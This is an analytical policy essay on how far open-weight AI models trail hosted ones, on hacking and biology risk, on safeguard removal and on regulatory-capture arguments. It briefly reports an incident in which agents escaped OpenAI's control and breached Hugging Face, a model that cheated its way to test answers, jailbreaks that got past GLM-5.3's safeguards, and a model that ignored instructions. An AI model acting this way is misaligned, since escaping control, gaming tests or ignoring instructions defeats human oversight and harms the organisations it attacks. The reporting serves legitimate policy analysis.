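The capability gap is the time by which the best open-weight models trail the best hosted ones. Evaluators usually measure it by finding the earliest hosted model that scored about the same as an open-weight model and counting the months between their releases.

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first estimate, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. The easiest suited a technically minded novice, and the hardest needed an expert with at least ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

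AISI also had the models attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI trusted this result less because it had only a few such simulations. Overall, it estimated that open-weight models lagged by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025.

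AISI warned that it could not predict from these results whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By December, an open-weight model had matched it. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model, whose weights were released in November, performed about as well on three new simulated networks as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

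CAISI combined the results of several tests using a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model ability together. The research group Epoch AI also combines many tests, and publishes a general index and a hacking index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used the hacking index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, used general benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis.

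| Source | Date | Ability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General | About 3 months |
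| AISI | December 2026 | Hacking | About 5 months |

Raschka's figure is for Kimi K3.1 Pro. He put the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models' weights, the gap would therefore roughly double, at least for a while.

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of test can nearly double the estimated gap for the same model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis scores to match GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which puts GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind. CAISI matched the same model with GPT-5.2, which came out six months before GLM-5.2.

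Open-weight models tend to compare better with closed models on public tests than on private ones. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 almost the same score, about 91 per cent. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 61. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones. Strong models also tend to score near the top of older tests, which hides differences between them. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

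Epoch AI's figures suggest that open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general ability, while CAISI's suggest the opposite. Results also vary a lot between hacking tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws. But the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that this was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

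Moonshot's Kimi K3 was similarly uneven. It came close to the best American models on general benchmarks, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind them at hacking. On ExploitBench, the leading models managed to run their own code on the target, the most serious kind of attack, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. It did complete the whole attack on "The Last Ones" once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the best hosted models.

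Scores can mislead in other ways. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a model getting credit it had not properly earned. "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

The measured gap also depends on which dates evaluators use. Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it, so a count that starts at the public announcement understates its lead. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October but published the weights in November, which adds a month for anyone who needs a downloadable copy. A single release can also change the gap abruptly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found its widest gap, almost ten months, in December 2024, while *How far behind are open models?* found its narrowest around January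 2025, when DeepSeek published R1.

Even a perfect measure of ability would leave out cost. AISI calculated that one long attempt to attack a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. An attacker could make 71 attempts with the DeepSeek model for the price of one with Opus, which might make up for some of the DeepSeek model's weakness. But the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year. So the gap may be a few months for a well-funded criminal group and closer to a year for someone with a home computer.

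Most of these measurements concern hacking or general ability, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about anything else from its results. There is less evidence on biology, the area that worries Dario Amodei most. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind the leading hosted models on both cyber and biology tasks.

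### What a few months are worth

In the earlier worked example, publishing a model added 115 units of expected harm because nobody else published an equal one for two years. Now suppose that an equally capable open-weight model, with the same hidden danger, arrives after six months (L = 6). People would then cause the later harm anyway, using the other model. The harm due to this release is:

p × h × (L − t) = 0.05 × 100 × (6 − 1) = 25 units

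With a gap of three months the answer is 10 units, and with a gap of ten months it is 45.

A short gap also reduces the benefits of publishing. If openness is worth 10 units a month, publishing now brings 60 units of benefit instead of 240, because the public would have had the other model after six months. Publishing is worthwhile if openness brings more than 25 ÷ 6, or about 4.2, units a month, compared with 4.8 when there was no rival. Expecting someone else to publish soon is therefore a good reason to think that the decision matters less, but only a weak reason to publish.

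The delay prevents more harm if defenders use it to repair software. Once the other model arrives, it will cause an expected 0.05 × 100 × 18 = 90 units of harm over the remaining 18 months. If defenders with early access can halve that harm through repairs in the first six months, they prevent another 45 units, more than the 25 prevented by the delay itself. This counts only repairs they would not have made in time if the weights had been public.

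About five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar hacking abilities "have now arrived". On that account, the partners in Project Glasswing had a head start of about five months. But Anthropic competes with Z.AI and has an interest in showing that its caution worked, and Barry's estimate implies that GLM-5.3 was somewhat further behind than Anthropic suggested.

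Patching was already the slowest step for those partners, and a published repair can itself help attackers. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use a published repair to work out an attack before users had received the update. A developer that withholds a model to give defenders time should therefore judge whether the delay helped mainly by the number of repairs people have installed, rather than the number of flaws found.

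### If every developer expects the others to publish

The 25-unit figure assumes that the other company will publish its model regardless of what the first one does. Suppose instead that there is only a 50 per cent chance of this, and that otherwise nobody else publishes an equally capable model for two years. The expected harm from the release is then 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 115 = 70 units. A developer that treats a rival's release as certain when it is only likely can badly underestimate the effect of its own release.

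The assumption can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose five companies have equally dangerous models, and each expects another to publish within a month. Given that expectation, each company sets L = 1 and correctly calculates 0.05 × 100 × (1 − 1) = 0 units of harm. All five conclude that publishing is harmless and publish, together causing 115 units of harm that none of them counts as its own.

Companies weigh other considerations before publishing a model. Meta has withheld its most capable models, and Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks. If one company's restraint makes another more likely to wait, withholding achieves more than the formula shows. But few companies will want to wait alone, which strengthens the case for a government rule that binds them all.

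### Kimi K3 and distillation

Rivals' progress may also depend on training their models on answers from a leader's model. If so, the leader can lengthen the gap by restricting who can query its model. In the example, lengthening the gap from six months to nine would raise the harm due to publication from 25 units to 40, so withholding would be worth more.

The White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique.

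The timing makes it implausible that Kimi K3 is mainly a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out distillation. Because of the June shutdown, Fable was available for only about 18 days before Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, which is almost certainly too short to train so large a model from scratch. But a company can do most of the training first and then fine-tune the model on a stronger model's answers, which takes far less time. Moonshot could also have used older Claude models, which had been on sale for months.

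The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's poor results at hacking. This is plausible because Fable passed many cybersecurity questions to a weaker model, so anyone copying its answers would have learned less about attacks. But Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into other skills.

Later evidence about distillation in general is also mixed. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. All three spoke anonymously, and Washington's view also supports its case for tighter controls.

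GLM-5.3 is some evidence that followers can catch up without access to the leading model. Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, so Z.AI could not simply have bought access and collected its answers, but it had a model with broadly similar hacking abilities within about five months. However, GPT-5.5 made a comparable jump in hacking ability, and OpenAI put it on general sale in April, which weakens this evidence. A developer that limits its model to selected partners may gain little extra time if a competitor sells access to one that is nearly as good.

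## Whether public weights help attackers more than defenders

When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers and defenders can download them on the same day. The companies that signed the July letter thought this access would strengthen defence. Dario Amodei replied in Anthropic's July statement that the opposite seemed "at least as likely", especially in biology.

The tests that Amodei wants before release can measure how well a model attacks or repairs software. They would not be enough to determine whether public weights help attackers more than defenders, because that also depends on things outside the model, such as how quickly a hospital installs an update.

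### What tips the balance

A model that speeds up both sides can still leave some people worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers need 30 days to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack, and that a company and a hospital each need 60 days to install the repair. Both are exposed for 30 days. A new model then cuts the attackers' time to 5 days. If the company uses the same model to cut its own time to 20 days, its exposure falls to 15 days, but a hospital that still needs 60 days is now exposed for 55.

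Attackers also need only one way in, while defenders have to guard every one, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* points out. The paper adds that current AI tools are too unreliable for defenders to fully trust them on the systems attackers are most likely to target. If an attacker's model makes a mistake, the attacker can usually try again, but a defender's model may shut down the hospital network it was meant to protect. The paper also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards the view that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term.

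The cost of hardware limits both attackers and defenders. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 each have 753 billion weights. Stored at half a byte per weight, either model would fill five Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $125,000 in total. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced attackers pose most of the danger from the largest open-weight models. This may change, because criminals don't need to own the hardware. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects a black market in which some criminals run open-weight models and sell access to others, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords. Honest organisations can rent the same models from legal hosts, so cost does not clearly favour either side.

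Refusals by hosted services hinder honest users more than attackers. A filter can check what someone asks for but usually not why. An attacker can lie about the purpose or use a stolen account, while a security team that follows the rules has to stop. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) warned that defenders might turn to Chinese models if American ones were "artificially hobbled". One American company had already turned to a Chinese model.

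### How Hugging Face investigated its breach

In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents got in through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. They reached some internal datasets, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with public models. Its AI-based alert system detected the intrusion.

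The investigators had a log of more than 17,000 events. They wanted AI agents to reconstruct the timeline, find out which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model there also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

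The case is good evidence that open weights can help in an emergency, when there is no time to ask a provider for permission. It is weaker evidence that open weights help defenders more than attackers, because a hosted model with looser filters could probably have done the same analysis. Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other organisations to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need one, though few have Hugging Face's hardware or expertise.

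At the time, Hugging Face did not know which model the attackers had used. The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's escaped agents, so a closed model had carried out the attack, and an open one had helped with the defence. But the attack happened because OpenAI lost control of a test, so it is weak evidence of what criminals would do with published weights.

Providers can reduce refusals by approving defenders in advance. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, advised organisations to apply for Trusted Access for Cyber so that they could use a Daybreak Blue model for investigations. An open letter on OpenAI's website asked AI companies to give access, money and training to defenders of critical infrastructure who lack resources. Approval would have solved Hugging Face's problem with refusals, but its investigators would still have had to send sensitive data to another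 company.

### How long safeguards last in a published model

GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face partly because the investigators could use it without an outside filter. Attackers who download the model have the same advantage. CAISI warned in its assessment that they can also bypass the model's built-in safeguards, no matter how well those safeguards resist trick prompts.

The Llama 2 experiment showed that deliberate fine-tuning removes a model's refusals cheaply, but fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident. According to Tse and colleagues, this sometimes happens with common, harmless datasets, so a business that adapts a model to its own documents may make it less safe without noticing.

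Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers made the most dangerous version they could, because they assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards. They trained the model to stop refusing requests and to do as well as possible in biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, gpt-oss advanced what open-weight models could do only slightly, if at all. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

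*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model on a biology test of practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The top models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert.

OpenAI's approach was sensible because it did not rely on refusals that anyone could remove. But such a test can only show what one team achieved with one budget, and GLM-5.3 shows that further training can add a lot. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, Z.AI started from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and made every improvement through further training. The score on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into working attacks, rose from 24.4 to 54.4 per cent. Z.AI wrote that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Because GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, another group with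 enough money and skill could in principle have made a similar improvement. Developers that test a model's worst case before publication therefore have to allow for training methods they haven't tried.

A more durable safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. The filtering did not make the models noticeably worse at unrelated tasks, and they withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about such threats. But they could still use dangerous information given to them, for example through a search tool. They were also far smaller than current models such as Kimi K3, which has about 400 times as many weights, and larger models may learn more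 from the few harmful documents that a filter misses.

Modular training tries to deal with those missed documents. The developer trains the model on some or all of the dangerous material in a way that collects the knowledge in one part of the network, then deletes that part before publication. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this by removing biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia. Their method handled labelling mistakes better than filtering did. Restoring the knowledge through hostile fine-tuning also took seven times as many steps as it did after a common method of erasing knowledge from a finished model. Amodei called such methods promising, but he did not claim they already make a frontier model safe to publish.

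Filtering and modular training are better suited to removing dangerous capabilities in biology than in hacking. A model can write excellent code without any information about how to grow a virus. But finding a security flaw takes much the same understanding of software as fixing one, so removing a model's ability to hack would probably also make it less useful for defense.

### The warnings about GLM-5.3

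On 17 August 2026 Brockman warned that an open-weight model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that he linked to the launch page of GLM-5.3.

Brockman gave no measurements of GLM-5.3 and no example of an attack that used an open-weight model. His main evidence was the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI's own agents had carried out. He admitted that the company had underestimated what its models could do.

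He was also more hopeful about defence than the warning suggests. OpenAI is training models to write very secure code, and he thinks AI could mathematically prove that important programs are secure. As a small demonstration, he had asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a model on general sale, to check his personal website. It found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them in an hour. The example shows that hosted models do not refuse all security work. But a simple website with one owner is about the easiest thing to repair, whereas a water company may have to test a change on old equipment for weeks before installing it.

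Z.AI's own tests give a more detailed picture of what GLM-5.3 can do. Baptista and Chen reported its scores next to those of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to organisations it has vetted:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
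| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as the restricted model at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. This slightly favours defenders, who can repair a flaw without building an attack, while attackers need one that works. The advantage may not last. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which came out about two months earlier, even though Z.AI had mainly meant to improve the model's ability to find flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

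Anthropic published its own analysis, by Fasano and colleagues, on 29 September. In simulated tests, simple ways of getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.AI's "lax safeguards" significantly increased the hacking abilities available to malicious users, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

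The comparison is useful for judging how easily an unskilled person can misuse each model. It is less useful for judging the publication of the weights, because better refusals would not have stopped anyone able to fine-tune them and would mainly have delayed everyone else until somebody shared an altered copy.

Independent testers have confirmed that GLM-5.3 is a strong model. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. According to AsiaOne, the security firm Irregular found that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. That fault is probably worse for a defender who gives the model access to a live network than for a criminal who doesn't care what it breaks.

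In Z.AI's framework with Concordia AI, Tse and colleagues count security among the benefits of open weights. They argue that defenders can adapt a model, run it on their own machines and respond faster without depending on a few closed providers.

How much attackers gain also depends on their skill. Roye Bass, an analyst at the security firm Halcyon, said in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that with GLM-5.2, criminals could now build tools they used to buy from one another. But another researcher told Axios that many of the AI-generated attacks seen so far "just aren't that good right now", because few criminals know how to use AI to work on a much larger scale. Both spoke in June, before GLM-5.3. Attackers also need less skill as models learn to carry out more of an attack by themselves.

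In cybersecurity, public weights probably help organisations that have security staff and can install security fixes within days, but probably hurt those that patch slowly, including many hospitals and utilities. Withholding a model would help the slower organisations mainly if somebody used the delay to fix their systems.

### Why biology may be different

Software companies can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of computers, but nobody can update human bodies that way. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone use widely available materials to turn a virus into a weapon quickly. He argues that defence would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and deliver Covid-19 vaccines. People have to design, test and manufacture a vaccine, then persuade the public to take it.

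AI could also speed up defence, but defence is so much slower than attack to begin with that this might not be enough. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that preparing an attack takes six months and mounting a full defence takes three years, leaving people exposed for 30 months. If AI makes both sides twice as fast, the attack takes three months and the defence 18. The public is still exposed for 15 months, and more people can attack. With software, a similar gain in speed might reduce the exposure to days.

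Publishing the weights also helps biological defenders less than it helps computer security teams. Vaccine laboratories and public health agencies are known institutions that a company hosting a model can verify. Some scientists would benefit from a model that never refuses a legitimate question about a virus, but few have to analyse dangerous material within hours, as Hugging Face did in its emergency.

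Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic could detect these attempts because it hosts its models.

The usual reply is that information is not the main obstacle. Growing cells, keeping samples free of contamination and working out why an experiment failed are practical skills that people learn slowly in the lab. An attacker also needs equipment and biological materials, and suppliers can check who is ordering them. If these are the main obstacles, a model that answers every question correctly may still not help a beginner make anything dangerous.

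### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested this reply directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on tasks that resemble steps in making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use leading AI models and the rest to use the internet alone.

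The AI models made no significant difference to the main result. Of the people with AI, 5.2 per cent completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those without it. On the written tests, however, the best models of the same period came close to human experts. The contrast supports the view that knowing what to do in a laboratory is very different from being able to do it.

The trial does not rule out a benefit from AI. Only nine people completed the core tasks, so it could have missed anything short of a very large effect. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69 per cent of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the group without AI, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the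 plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

The participants were also all novices, who are only one kind of possible attacker. Trained biologists already have many of the practical skills the novices lacked, and might gain more from a model that helps with design or unfamiliar methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* argues that evaluators should state which attackers they have in mind, including their knowledge, organisation, money and time, because a result for one group may not hold for another. It notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

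The trial also cannot show what later models would do. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and the trial took place more than a year ago, so the open-weight models of December 2026 are already stronger than the hosted models the novices used. A newer model might be better at explaining a technique, spotting a mistake in a photograph or planning several weeks of work, but someone would have to repeat the trial to find out how much that helps.

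In biology, the evidence of harm so far is weak, so the case for withholding weights rests on what stronger models may do and how bad a single successful attack could be. The trial gives some reason to think that publishing a model as capable as those of mid-2025 would not help most novices very much. But there is no quick defence against a biological attack, which is a good reason to require better evidence on biological risk than on hacking risk before publishing a much stronger model.

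Getting that evidence in time will be difficult. Hong and colleagues finished their experiment in August 2025 and published the results six months later. By then an open-weight model may have matched the ones they tested. For laboratory results to inform a decision about publishing weights, evaluators would have to begin trials on hosted frontier models before anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

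## Whether safety arguments serve commercial interests

The loudest warnings about GLM-5.3 came from Anthropic and OpenAI, which lose sales when customers switch to open-weight models. Critics think this gives the two companies a financial reason to exaggerate the danger. Many companies that defend open weights have a financial reason to understate the danger.

### The charge of regulatory capture

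Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the firms they were meant to restrain. Critics argue that AI safety rules could have this effect. A lab that hosts its own model is the only seller of that model, and an open-weight model of similar quality would force the lab to cut its prices. Safety rules that open-weight developers can't meet would protect the lab's sales.

Some rules would favour large developers because complying with them is expensive. Suppose that complying with a rule costs $20 million a year. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg story that Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026. The rule would cost Anthropic 0.03 per cent of its revenue, while a start-up with annual revenue of $10 million could not afford to comply.

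Other rules would require developers to control how people use their models. This would favour labs that host their models, because no developer can control downloaded copies, however much it spends. AI Frontiers therefore argues that licensing, export controls and liability for other people's misuse all put open developers at a disadvantage.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, has repeatedly argued that safety arguments serve commercial interests. In October 2025, while still in that post, he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. The Decoder linked the attack to Anthropic's support for SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and reported that Anthropic's co-founder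 Jack Clark found it "perplexing". In August 2026 Sacks said that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and would leave models waiting for approval.

Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, makes a milder version of the argument that does not assume bad faith. He says the loudest safety arguments came at about the time models became cheap, which he calls "not evidence of a conspiracy" but "just where the incentives point".

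The timing is weaker evidence than Krikorian suggests. He himself traces the dispute to 2023, when Dario Amodei told Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path". At the time, no open-weight model came close to the best hosted ones. OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, before it had any product to sell.

### Insincerity, bias and unfair rules

People who say that safety arguments serve commercial interests may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence:

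| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The labs do not believe their own warnings | Internal documents, or conduct that makes no sense if the danger is real |
| The labs believe the warnings, but their interests distort their judgement | Repeated errors in the labs' favour, found by comparing their claims with outside tests |
| The rules would favour the labs, whatever anyone believes | The text of the rules, and data on who pays, who waits and who stops publishing |

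The charge of insincerity is the most serious and has the least support. Sacks and Krikorian offer no internal documents to back it. According to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026), Sacks has conceded that Anthropic may have acted for ideological reasons rather than to shut out competitors.

Bias is much more likely than deliberate deception, because it requires no dishonesty. People who own shares in a lab that sells hosted models, and work all day with others who do, could easily come to overrate the danger of its competitors. There is little evidence of this so far. Anthropic implied that GLM-5.3 was about five months behind its own model at hacking, while Epoch AI's outside estimate was six to seven, so Anthropic's error made the open-weight model look more threatening. But Japan's AI Safety Institute confirmed the large jump in ability that had alarmed Anthropic. Showing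 a pattern would require comparing many of a lab's claims with later independent results.

The claim about unfair rules can be true even if everyone at the labs is honest and clear-headed, and anyone can test it by reading the rules. In 2026 the federal government mostly did the opposite of what the critics feared, so any attempt by Anthropic to capture federal regulation was going badly. The government's June order shut down Anthropic's models, its August framework exempted open-weight models, and both House bills would put lighter duties on a company that earns little because it gives its best model away.

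The critics have a better case against some other proposals. AI Frontiers describes bipartisan proposals in Congress that would have allowed open release only for frontier models judged low-risk. It also lists states that have tried to make developers liable when others misuse or modify their models. Open developers would find that liability much harder to limit than hosts would.

### When a speaker's motive matters

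Nobody can recall published weights, as even Z.AI accepts, and Anthropic benefits when people believe this. Having a motive to make an argument does not make the argument wrong, and outsiders have little reason to ask about the motive when they can check the facts.

Dean Ball, who criticised Anthropic's "secret sabotage" of AI research on Fable 5, had an interest too. About a week later, Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he would lead a new policy team at OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. Readers might reasonably question his impartiality, but they could judge his criticism against the policy itself, which Anthropic had described in its system card.

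A company's motives matter more when it reports something that only it can see, such as a private test or a count of attempted attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new open-weight models are dangerous, and that a neutral tester flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. The tester would flag 16 dangerous models and 8 safe ones, so a flagged model would have a 67 per cent chance of being dangerous.

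If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, a lab that hosts its models and gains from alarm might warn about 95 per cent of the dangerous ones and 60 per cent of the safe ones. It would then give 19 correct warnings and 48 false ones, so a warning would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 20 per cent to only 28 per cent. The warning is weak evidence of danger, but the lab's interest in giving it does not make it evidence that the model is safe.

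By the same arithmetic, people should give more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. If this lab said that a competitor's open-weight model was safe, the chance of danger would fall to 3 per cent. Z.AI's admission that GLM-5.3's hacking ability had developed faster than the company expected also deserves extra weight, since the admission could only encourage calls for restrictions.

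### A third of the work and 4 per cent of the money

The best-known figures about the labs' commercial interest come from Mozilla's *State of Open Source AI* report, published in July 2026. Mozilla estimates that open models do roughly a third of real-world AI work but collect only 4 per cent of the revenue. Krikorian calls the difference between the two numbers "the prize" in the fight over open models. Other sources give the same revenue share but a smaller share of usage:

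| Source | Open models' share of usage | Open models' share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Mozilla | About a third | 4% |
| Open Source Initiative, citing Mozilla's report | 20% | 4% |
| Nagle | About 20% | 4% |

The revenue figure probably comes from a study that the economists Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue finished in 2025. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) reported that closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* attributes the 20 per cent figure to Mozilla's report. The "third" is open-weight models' share of the tokens processed by late 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach many companies' models through one interface (Business Standard, 2026).

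Mozilla therefore seems to have combined a newer usage figure with an older revenue figure. If open models account for 20 per cent of usage and 4 per cent of revenue, closed models cost (96 ÷ 80) ÷ (4 ÷ 20) = 6 times as much for the same usage, which matches the average price difference Nagle found. If open models account for a third of usage and 4 per cent of revenue, closed models would have to cost about 12 times as much. The price gap may have widened since the study, but it is at least as likely that Mozilla mismatched the figures.

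All these estimates rely on data from OpenRouter, which handles only about 1 per cent of global spending on AI models through APIs. The data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so they may overstate the share of open models. They also exclude people who run open models on their own machines, which has the opposite effect, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Token counts are also a poor measure of what work is worth. Sorting a million customer emails may use far more tokens than finding a serious fault in a bank's software, but the bank will pay more to have the fault found. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models tend to be used for high-value tasks and open models for high-volume, cheaper ones. That would explain part of the difference between usage and revenue without any unfairness. In June 2026 the five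 models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter were all open-weight, but closed models received more requests.

On these figures, open models have so far taken little of the hosted labs' revenue. But Nagle estimates that customers would save about $24.8 billion a year, or 70 per cent of their spending on running language models, if they always chose the best model by price and measured performance. Much of that would come out of the hosted labs' revenue.

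The estimate leaves out some good reasons to pay more. Hosted labs may offer contractual assurances, and changing models can disrupt software that already works. In Mozilla's survey, 79 per cent of developers used open models but only 51 per cent had put one into a finished product, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. The firm that ran the survey blamed a lack of tools and support. The hosted labs have a strong motive to slow open models down, but these figures are not evidence that they have acted on it.

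### Who gains from open weights

The companies that defend open weights also have interests. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that self-interest has largely taken over the debate on all sides. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says that open models are a lifeline for academic research, including his own.

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. If three or four giant labs did most of that work, they could design their own chips and buy fewer from Nvidia. Artzi points out that Nvidia is safer when the work is spread among many companies, none of them strong enough to design its own chips.

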